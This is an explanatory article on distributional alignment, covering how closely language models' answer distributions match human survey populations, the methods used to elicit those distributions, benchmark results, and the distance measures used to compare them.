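# Distributional alignment of language models with human populations: metrics, benchmarks and conditional distributions

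## What it means for a model to match a population

Distributional alignment is how closely the distribution of a language model's answers or decisions matches that of a stated human population. Researchers measure it by asking a model and a sample of people the same question and comparing how often each answer comes up. "Alignment" here means resemblance, whereas elsewhere in AI safety it usually means that a system does what people intend or value. Social scientists are interested in this measurement because they would like to use models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents, while developers and critics of chatbots want to know whose views these products pass on.

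### Questions without an answer key

When pollsters asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41.2% of respondents in the United States chose the economy, as did 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put the same question to a chat model from Anthropic, which gave the economy a probability of 1.35%.

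Accuracy, the usual score for a model, does not work here because no answer is correct. Treating the majority's choice as correct would give full marks for the United States to a model that always picked democracy, which would leave out two in five Americans. The poll gives the share of respondents who chose each answer, so a fair comparison needs shares from the model too. Such divided questions are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer draws more than 60% of respondents in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey answers built by Durmus and colleagues.

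### Where a model's distribution comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. After a multiple-choice question, the possible next tokens include the letters A, B, C and D, so the model has computed a distribution over the answers before it produces one.

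Training explains why that distribution might resemble a human one. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose that writers in the training text give answer y to some question with frequency p(y), and the model gives it probability q(y). The average penalty is then −Σ p(y) log q(y), which is smallest when q equals p for every answer. A model that always put nearly all its probability on the most common answer would do badly, because it would receive a large penalty whenever a writer gave a different one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, infer that this training pushes a model to give answers in the same proportions as the people who wrote the text. A model with only this training is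 called a base model.

The people who wrote a model's training text are not a representative sample of the public, and how often they mention something doesn't match how often they believe or see it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Most people who use a language model use a post-trained one, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give responses that people rate highly. Wagner and Abend point out that this training rewards single responses and never the spread of responses, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best-scoring response. Developers add a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, which preserves some of the spread. Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to illustrate the different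 aims a model can have. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates the coin should answer "heads" in 60% of its replies, a model that tries to be right should answer "heads" every time, and a model that reports the odds should write "60%".

Early measurements fit this account. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer option. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from US survey answers, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. From the base to the post-trained version, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma.

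*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) points the same way in a much larger test. Using records of 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments, it found that post-trained models predicted responses slightly worse than base models did. The gap widened in newer generations of Qwen, an open model family. Accuracy also fell, so lost variety cannot be the whole explanation. If post-training only sharpened the distribution, the most likely answer would stay the same and accuracy would not fall.

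The rule has exceptions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), post-training brought one open model closer to answers from the World Values Survey, possibly because its tuning data resembled that survey's global population. Results also depend on how the model is asked. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that base models were better at producing individual answers that together match the human distribution, while post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentages when asked.

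A user can also shift the distribution by changing the text before the question, for example by telling the model to answer as a person or group with stated characteristics (persona prompting). The shift can overshoot the population's actual answers. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% without a persona and 73.9% when asked how someone from Russia would respond. With the Russian persona, "morally acceptable" got 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians had chosen it.

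### Four kinds of match

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for models of human behaviour, has a convenient notation. Slightly shortened, it is p(y | x, c), the probability of behaviour y from a person with characteristics x in situation c. The behaviour may be a survey answer, a vote or a bid. The characteristics include age or party, and can usefully include what the person knows, such as how much an item in an auction is worth to them. The situation covers the wording of the question or the rules of the game.

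The formula gives a separate conditional distribution for each kind of person. Averaging over the population gives the marginal distribution, p(y | c) = Σ p(x) p(y | x, c), where the sum runs over all values of x and p(x) is the share of people with characteristics x. When each person gives several answers, the joint distribution, p(y₁, y₂ | c), describes how often each combination occurs. A model can also be compared with the answers of particular people.

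| What matches | Example | Why another match can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | Share of all voters who back a candidate | Errors in one group can cancel opposite errors in another. |
| Conditional distribution | Share among churchgoing voters over 60 | Correct groups add up to a wrong total if the simulated sample mixes them in the wrong proportions. |
| Joint distribution | Share who back the candidate and also want stricter gun laws | The right combinations of answers can come from the wrong people. |
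| Each individual's answer | Whether one particular voter backs the candidate | Guessing everyone's likeliest answer scores many hits and erases the minority. |

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an extreme case in which a model's errors cancel. Two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. Option A is chosen by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so half the population chooses it. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also predicts half for the population. The total variation distance between the model's and the humans' answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, is zero for the population and 0.6 within each group.

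A model can also match every marginal distribution and still get the joint distribution wrong. Suppose the same half of a population answers yes to each of two questions. If a model gets each marginal right but draws the two answers independently, only a quarter of its simulated people say yes to both, compared with half of the real population. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) documents this type of failure in an experiment where people chose between profiles that varied on several attributes. The models matched people fairly closely on each attribute alone, but much less closely on whole profiles or individual choices.

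Predicting individuals accurately can conflict with matching the group's distribution. If 60% of a group answer yes and nothing distinguishes its members, guessing yes for everyone is right 60% of the time but gives a distribution of 100% yes. Answering yes at random 60% of the time gives the right distribution but is right about individuals only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Huang and colleagues found a similar tension in practice. General-purpose models understated the diversity of human responses, while models specially trained on behavioural data preserved more of it but often did worse at predicting individuals. In tests by Binz and colleagues, adding a participant's age, nationality, education and similar facts to the prompt left the prediction of that participant's responses almost unchanged.

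Some kinds of match imply others. A model that matches the joint distribution of answers also matches the marginal distribution of each answer, and a model that predicted every person's answer to every question would match the population in every other way too. But people do not answer exactly the same way each time, which limits how accurately a model can predict individual answers. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which models given long interviews predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

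### Silicon samples, opinion polls and pluralism

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) popularized simulated survey samples in *Out of One, Many*, calling them "silicon samples". They used real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each from answers about traits including race, gender, age, ideology and party. They ended each backstory with words such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, gave to each candidate. In the notation above, a model trained on internet text has the wrong p(x), because internet users are not representative of the electorate. Taking the backstories from a representative survey supplies the right p(x), so the model has to provide only p(y | x, c).

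GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to those of the survey's participants. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% in the survey, and gave Donald Trump 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016 and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Most subgroups also matched well, but in 2020 the simulated vote agreed with the real one for only 53% of pure independents, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues did not claim to simulate specific individuals. Later work has made their results look less robust. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined another of their studies, on how survey answers go together, and found that the correlation between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on choices such as the model and the prompt.

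Santurkar and colleagues asked whose opinions a model gives by default. They put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Every group resembled the US public more closely than any of the models did. Durmus and colleagues extended the method across countries with 2,556 questions and found that their model's default answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

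Sorensen and colleagues then named this property distributional pluralism and distinguished it from two other ways a model can handle disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three with an imaginary city considering more car-free streets, where residents split 50, 30 and 20% over three options. Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out every defensible position. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a perspective the user specifies, such as priority for people with limited mobility, and reasons faithfully from it. Under distributional pluralism, it gives the three answers in 50, 30 and 20% of its replies. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) turned the distributional version into a benchmark score averaged over groups and questions.

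### Simulating people and advising them

The purpose of simulation is to match the population. Anthis and colleagues want data that a researcher can use as if it came from human subjects, and they treat diversity as a central requirement. They cite a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. The models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. A researcher who piloted the game on those models would be misled about how people play it. Newer models still fall short in some cases. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 diverged meaningfully from the human reference samples.

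Whether an assistant should mirror human disagreement is disputed. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity, and that the usual training on preferences treats disagreement as noise around an average. Evidence that models give uniform advice supports their argument somewhat. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action, asked ten people about each, and sampled 20 replies from each of 25 models. Even where people split evenly, a model's replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Single replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so switching assistants would seldom give a user different advice. However, the prompts told the models to commit to one course of action, and more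 of them would presumably hedge in ordinary use.

Several papers question whether a model should match a population exactly. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe rather than a benchmark, partly because a model that exactly reproduced public opinion would also reproduce public prejudice. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model expresses harmful opinions as often as people hold them. They also concede that nobody has settled which population a general chatbot should represent, and that random variation in answers is unwelcome in settings such as customer support. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that not every preference people express deserves to be voiced or acted on.

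Matching a distribution also has a practical difficulty, because a user who asks once receives one draw and never sees the spread. For someone who wants advice on a divided question, an answer that lays out the main positions conveys the disagreement better than a random pick among them, even though such answers would match no population's distribution. Taubenfeld and colleagues do not propose that assistants sample their advice from the distribution of public opinion, and they leave the ideal behaviour open. They worry that one model that takes the same side of a divided question with millions of users pushes all of them in the same direction.

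## Getting a distribution out of the model

Researchers obtain a model's distribution in four main ways, called elicitation methods, and the choice of method can change the result more than the choice of model does. When Meister and colleagues read GPT-4's token probabilities, the model appeared to match human opinion less well than a uniform guess. It was one of the two best models they tested when they asked it to write out percentages for the same questions and groups.

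One of their examples is a Pew question about whether people need to believe in God to be good and moral. 54.8% of respondents chose "important" (A) and 45.2% chose "not important" (B). Each method below estimates the corresponding percentages for the model.

### Token probabilities

The researcher writes the question, lists the lettered options and ends the prompt where the answer should come, then takes the next-token probabilities of A and B and divides each by their sum. If A had 0.72 and B had 0.08, with 0.20 on other tokens, the model's distribution would be 90% A and 10% B. This method needs only one pass through the model and adds no sampling noise, which helps explain why early studies used it.

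Some companies give no access to these probabilities, and others give only part of them. When *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option could be missing. A reply may also open with words such as "My answer is", and then the first token's probabilities are of little use. Answers several tokens long take a lot of computation. For a choice among 300 airports, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports 300 to 900 passes through the model per distribution. A model that reasons before answering may settle on an option while reasoning, so the probabilities afterwards no longer describe the original choice.

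The layout of the answer options also matters. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany, using eight elicitation methods and ten open-weight models. They listed the options with and without letters, in the original order and reversed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement across these layouts among the larger models was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.74 when software forced the model to write one valid option. The researchers advise against using token probabilities for simulated surveys.

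### Repeated sampling

A researcher can ask the model the same question in many separate conversations, take one answer from each and count the results. In a silicon sample, the prompt in each call describes a different person. The method works with any model, including one that writes free text, but it needs many calls. If the true share of an answer is p, the standard error after n independent calls is √(p(1−p)/n), so an evenly split question needs 100 calls for a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 calls for 2.5.

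Calling a model repeatedly does not produce a distribution if every call returns the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected the output, but the model gave the more likely option every time instead of sampling.

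The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the token probabilities before sampling by dividing the gap between the log-probabilities of any two options. In some of these tests the gap was above 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Odds of 70 to 30 correspond to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature between 16 and 17, but the interface allowed a maximum of 2.

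Varying the persona restores only some of the spread. It adds differences between kinds of people, but disagreement among people of the same kind is still mostly missing. Jang and colleagues made 50 calls for each of 100 combinations of persona and survey question, and in 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. Shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error of the pooled answers by 21%. This uses the model's sensitivity to option order and wording to add variety, but that variety may not resemble human disagreement.

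Asking the model to reason first does not reliably help. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared repeated model samples with a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced people's preferences under each promotion reasonably well, but not the variability and extremes in how many packs people bought. Prompting for explicit reasoning worsened the match between the distributions.

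### A written sequence of answers

The researcher can instead ask for 30 simulated answers in one reply, such as ABBABAAB..., and count the letters. Because the earlier letters are part of the text, the model can compensate for a run of As by writing more Bs. That improves the overall shares but makes the answers dependent on each other. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* when they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of all the digits it had already drawn. The digits were roughly uniform, but the model tended to avoid values close to the last one.

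Generating a sequence takes little compute but gives a coarse estimate. With 30 answers, shares can change only in steps of 3.3 percentage points. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115. Some older models also could not reliably follow the format. Llama 2 70B produced a valid sequence 3% of the time, compared with 97% for valid percentages. Since no answer in the sequence belongs to a particular simulated person, the sequence also cannot show how that person would answer the next question.

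### A verbalised distribution

In the fourth method, the model writes the percentages itself, for example "A: 55%, B: 45%". This requires only one call and no access to token probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues asked for percentages for each simulated person and averaged them within subgroups. Compared with first-token probabilities, this lowered the total variation distance by about 0.22 for votes in Germany's 2017 election and about 0.30 for its 2025 election. For the 2016 US election, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

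The models' gain on the 2025 survey is unlikely to come from reproducing poll results in their training data, because they were released before the survey or shortly after it. Memorization remains a possible explanation for older and more famous surveys.

Verbalising has its own weaknesses. The resulting distribution describes a group, or the uncertainty about one person, and contains no individual answers. Smaller models often get the format wrong, especially when a question has many options.

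### The 2024 benchmark

Meister and colleagues built the first benchmark designed to compare these methods. For each group g and question q they had a human distribution y and a model's distribution ŷ. Their score was the total variation distance between the two, averaged over Q questions and G groups:

A = (1/G) Σ_g (1/Q) Σ_q ½ Σ_k |y(k) − ŷ(k)|

where k runs over the answer options. Lower is better.

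The questions came from three datasets. OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues' collection of Pew survey questions, provided 100 contentious questions and the answers of Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. GlobalOpinionQA provided 100 questions on which countries disagreed strongly. For the third dataset, the researchers showed 346 people summaries of books, 235 in all, and asked how likely they were to read them, because they wanted a subject on which opinions are less directly political.

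They also varied what the prompt said about the group. In persona steering, the prompt only named the group. In few-shot steering, it also gave the group's actual answer percentages for five similar questions. A third version didn't mention the group.

In a preliminary check, GPT-4 was told a biased coin's probability of heads and asked to flip the coin. Its token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated ones, but a sequence of 30 flips and a verbalised distribution both came much closer. Ignorance about people cannot explain the error in the token probabilities, because the task involved no opinions and the prompt contained the right answer.

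The main results, averaged over the three datasets and the two kinds of steering, were as follows.

| Model | Verbalised | Sequence of 30 | Token probabilities | Knowledge-to-simulation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | unavailable | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | unavailable | 21% |
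| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |

A uniform guess, which gives every option equal probability, scored 0.363. Every verbalised distribution and every sequence did better than this, while every set of raw token probabilities did worse. Rescaling the probabilities using the human answers improved GPT-4's score to 0.273 but hardly helped Llama.

The last column measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to produce answers instead of describing them:

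gap = A(sequence) / A(verbalised) − 1

For GPT-4, the gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Using token probabilities instead of the sequence would make it 0.550/0.229 − 1, or about 140%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as simulation.

Some of GPT-4's 21% gap comes from the small number of draws. Suppose a perfect random generator drew 30 answers from GPT-4's own verbalised percentages. If the error in the percentages and the noise in the draws combined like independent errors, the score would be about √(0.229² + 0.115²) = 0.256, a gap of 12%. On this rough estimate, over half of GPT-4's gap would remain even if it sampled perfectly. Opus's 44% gap is too large to explain this way.

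A score near 0.23 is not very good either. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the percentages for the US opinion and book questions, and the workers' guesses scored 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalised distributions on the same questions. People are known to judge their political opponents' views poorly, and researchers would not replace a survey with participants' guesses about other people's answers.

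Answers to the book questions were harder to predict than answers to the political ones. A uniform guess scored 0.223 on the book questions (lower is better), and with persona steering no model beat it by any method. The personas produced stereotyped answers. On average, simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, whereas the real figures were 12% and 33%. Giving the models five real examples made this exaggeration much smaller and lowered the best scores to about 0.21, only slightly better than the uniform guess.

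### Later models

The models in that benchmark are now old, but asking for percentages still has an advantage. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, with about 100 respondents per question. They gave four models each respondent's age, sex, race, education, region and politics. One prompt asked for the answer that person would give, and the other asked for the probability that the person would choose each option. They pooled the results and compared them with the human answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance.

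The divergence was between 0.056 and 0.090 when models gave single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they were asked for distributions. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 0.090 to 0.011, while the share of individuals whose answer the model predicted correctly only changed from 58.7% to 58.3%. Asking for a distribution seems to have recovered the minority answers without making the model any better at predicting who gives them.

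However, part of the difference comes from the instruction in the single-answer prompt, because the best prediction for a specific person is the most likely answer rather than a random draw. The tests by Jang and colleagues avoid this problem because their prompts stated the percentages that the answers should follow.

Chen and colleagues also ran into the format problem. On World Values Survey questions, many of which have a ten-point scale, 85% of the distributions from Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of those from Haiku were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B produced no invalid replies. A limit of 100 tokens per reply may have contributed, since ten labelled probabilities nearly fill it.

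Single answers depended on details that should not matter. Reversing the order of the options changed 9.8% of Sonnet's predictions on the General Social Survey and 10.8% of Haiku's. Writing the same demographic facts as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%. Rerunning an identical prompt changed only 1.1% for Sonnet and 2.6% for Haiku. A study that uses one layout and reports only the variation between runs would greatly understate its uncertainty.

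In the BehaviorBench tests, Huang and colleagues found the same advantage for verbalised distributions in economic games. They rescaled all moves to run from 0 to 100 and measured how far, on average, probability had to move along that scale to turn the model's distribution into that of the human players. Claude Opus 5's distance was 26.7 with repeated sampling and 8.85 with verbalised distributions. Centaur, a model tuned on records of psychology experiments, did better with sampling (16.9) than with verbalising (32.3). It was trained on individual human choices, so it presumably learned to produce such choices and not to summarise them.

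Verbalised distributions are also fairly repeatable. Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked nine open-weight models where travellers with various personas would fly, given 300 US airports. They repeated each request up to 20 times. The five most likely destinations usually settled after a few repetitions, while the unlikely ones kept changing. In an earlier pilot, they sampled 300 single answers from Llama 3.3 70B for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a temperature of 1, 97% of the answers named O'Hare and 3% named Midway, both in Chicago. Verbalised distributions at the same temperature covered 34 destinations.

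A model can give repeatable answers that are wrong. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models gave the same top destination for only 30% of personas. Differences between the 8-billion-parameter model and the two larger ones were larger than the effect of changing the traveller's age, education or departure airport. Huang, Diggans and colleagues had no human travel data for comparison, but models that disagree this much cannot all be close to the truth. Averaging many replies from one model would give a more precise estimate of its distribution but would not reveal this error.

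### Describing and acting

A verbalised distribution shows what a model can report about a group. In a social simulation, however, each simulated person chooses one action at a time, and the outcome depends on those choices. Validating a model on the percentages it reports therefore does not validate a simulation that runs on its single answers.

Gu and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. Their prompt explicitly told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who watched and then struck the least-inspected server should succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would have succeeded 99.9% of the time, because the model almost never inspected one of the servers.

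Language models can describe a distribution more accurately than they sample from it, but their knowledge of the distribution is also incomplete. Jang and colleagues come close to attributing the whole problem to sampling. Across five tasks with stated targets, descriptions of the distribution were off by a total variation distance of 0.03, while eight prompts for single draws were off by 0.43 to 0.52. But a model can describe a target stated in the prompt by copying it. On 100 real opinion questions, where the prompt gave no target to copy, the verbalised distribution was off by 0.22. That was much better than the 0.46 of pooled personas, but still a substantial error.

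The model can state the probabilities and leave the random draw to a program. If the model writes "A: 70%, B: 30%", the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the simulated person answers A if the number is below 0.7. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), which studies ways to make models sample using words alone, acknowledges that a sampler in code gives unbiased draws efficiently. The random number can also go into the prompt. Gu and colleagues found that frontier models can convert a supplied random seed into a draw from a simple distribution, but fail when the conversion gets complicated.

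With enough draws, this closes the knowledge-to-simulation gap for a single question with a fixed list of options. It does not correct errors in the percentages themselves, so GPT-4's simulated respondents would still be about 0.229 away from the real ones. Simulating several linked answers is harder. The joint distribution factors as p(y₁, y₂ | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) p(y₂ | y₁, x, c), so the program has to draw the first answer, add it to the prompt and ask for new percentages for the second. If it draws both from separate marginal distributions, it loses the dependence between them. The benchmark by Meister and colleagues scored one question at a time, so good scores on it do not show that a model's percentages stay accurate as more earlier answers are added to the prompt. An open-ended conversation has no list of options to assign percentages to.

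The right method therefore depends on the purpose. A verbalised distribution from a capable post-trained model is the best starting point for estimating how a group would answer a survey question. To create individual respondents, a researcher can ask the model for percentages for each persona and draw from them with a program. Ahnert and colleagues best predicted individual answers on most of their surveys by forcing the model to choose a single valid option. Given the findings of Grief-Albert and colleagues, base models are better suited to repeated sampling. Token probabilities are still useful for showing how concentrated a model's answers are, and asking the model to write a sequence of answers is an easy way to get a varied batch when no sampler is available.

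Repeated sampling is still necessary when the model's own behaviour is the subject. Finding out what a chatbot's users will read, or how a company's bidding agent will bid, requires running the deployed system many times with its actual prompt. Adding an external sampler that the deployed system lacks would hide how uniform its outputs are.

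## Measuring the distance and the noise in it

Researchers commonly use several formulas to measure the gap between a model's percentages and people's, and these formulas can rank the same models differently. The measured gap also depends on how many people were surveyed, because even a model that matched the population perfectly would differ from a small sample of it.

### Distances on a five-point scale

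Suppose 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% of people choose the five answers from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). Model A never gives the extreme answers. Model B matches the human percentages for three answers but adds the 20% from "agree" to "strongly disagree". A uniform guess assigns 20% to each answer.

| Measure | Model A (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0) | Model B (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.1) | Uniform guess |
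|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kullback-Leibler, humans to model (bits) | infinite | infinite | 0.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.049 |
| Wasserstein (scale steps) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference in mean | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Difference in standard deviation | −0.32 | +0.10 | +0.32 |

Total variation distance is ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|, where p(k) and q(k) are the human and model shares of answer k. All three guesses score 0.2 because a fifth of the probability would have to move, regardless of how far. This suits a question about political parties, which have no natural order, but on this scale it means that Model B's confusion of agreement with strong disagreement gets the same score as Model A's missing extremes.

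The Kullback-Leibler divergence from humans to model, Σ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)), is the amount by which a model's average training penalty, −Σ p log q, exceeds its lowest possible value. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any answer that someone chose, so both models do infinitely worse than a guess made with no information about people. Researchers can replace the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on which number they choose. Replacing Model A's zeros with 0.001 gives a divergence of about 1.1 bits, while 0.000001 gives about 3.1.

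The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averaging the two results: ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m). With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the answers. It still penalises empty categories fairly heavily, which is why the uniform guess comes out best in the table. For small gaps, it shrinks with the square of the gap, so its values look deceptively small. For example, the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 52–48 split is 0.0003.

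The Wasserstein distance does take order into account. On an ordered scale with K answers it has a simple form based on cumulative shares:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, summed over k from 1 to K − 1

F(k) is the share of people who chose answer k or a lower one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. The human cumulative shares in the example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and Model B's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, adding up to 0.6 steps. Model A's gaps add up to only 0.2, because it just shifts some answers from the ends of the scale to the neighbouring options. The formula assumes all steps are equally large, so going from "neutral" to "agree" counts as much as going from "agree" to "strongly agree". The formula is meaningless for answers without an order.

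Dividing by K − 1, the longest possible move, puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) did this with a World Values Survey question on how important God is in people's lives, from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10. The Polish model Bielik-11B, prompted to answer as such a man, answered 5 in 90% of its replies. The distance was 0.365, or about 3.3 steps. This is more extreme than it may sound, because normalised Wasserstein distances have a lower maximum for models that stay near the middle of the scale. A model that always answers 5 can never be more than 5/9, or 0.56, away from any population.

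A single distance also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, therefore reported three measures: the absolute difference in means, the difference in standard deviations, and a normalised Wasserstein distance. They asked GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, for 20 demographic groups. When they asked for one person's answer 20 times, the standard deviation was on average 0.423 below the human one, mainly because the model often gave the same answer every time. When they asked for percentages, it was 0.042 above. The Wasserstein distance alone would not have shown that the model went from far too little disagreement to slightly too much.

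The mean and standard deviation alone are not enough either. The distribution (0.15, 0, 0.7, 0, 0.15) has the same mean and standard deviation as the human distribution in the example, but its total variation distance from it is 0.4, twice that of Models A and B.

Comparing values across measures requires knowing their scales. Moving probability p over a distance d changes the mean by at most p × d, so a difference in means cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance on the same scale. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a more general version of this. But for the percentages in the study by Gong and colleagues, the average difference in means was 0.147 and the average Wasserstein distance was 0.090. They must have scaled the two differently, so these figures don't show that the model's averages were worse than its distributions as a whole.

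### When two measures disagree

The choice of measure often matters little for a ranking based on thousands of questions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.92 between total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of survey answers and behavioural choices. Switching between the two measures changed the order only of models with nearly equal scores.

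In a smaller study, the models' apparent closeness to people depended heavily on the divergence measure. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to reproduce a published survey of 20 practitioners who handle alarms in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The models' answers were close to the practitioners' when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most models were far off when measured by chi-square divergence, which also changed their ranking markedly.

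Chi-square divergence, Σ (q(k) − p(k))²/p(k), divides each squared error by the human share p(k), so an error of a given size counts more on a rare answer than on a common one. Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this weighting, because the models reproduced the general shape of the answers but gave too much probability to options that few practitioners had chosen.

Suppose that 1% of people choose the first of two options and a model gives it 10%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.03 and the chi-square divergence is 0.82. The study converted these measures into agreement scores with different formulas, 1 − JSD and 1/(1 + χ²), which would give 0.97 and 0.55 here. Some of the contrast between the study's two results may come from this conversion. Both scores compare the same two distributions and differ mainly in how they weight rare answers, although Giarimpampa and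 colleagues describe the chi-square score as showing absolute fit and the Jensen-Shannon score as showing relative similarity.

A survey of 20 people measures rare answers worst. An option that 2% of practitioners would choose is missing from two thirds of such samples, and chi-square divergence is then infinite for any model that gives that option some probability. Chi-square divergence makes sense if a rare practice matters, for example because it is dangerous, and the human sample is large enough to show how rare it is.

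### Scores relative to a baseline

A total variation distance of 0.2 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. SimBench uses a uniform guess U:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

The score compares the human distribution, P, with the model's, Q. A perfect match scores 100, a model no better than the uniform guess scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. The best model tested scored 40.8, which means its error was about 40% lower than the uniform guess's.

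In the five-point example, Models A and B both score 0 because the uniform guess is also 0.2 away from the human distribution. If the same formula used the Wasserstein distance, Model A would score 50 and Model B −50.

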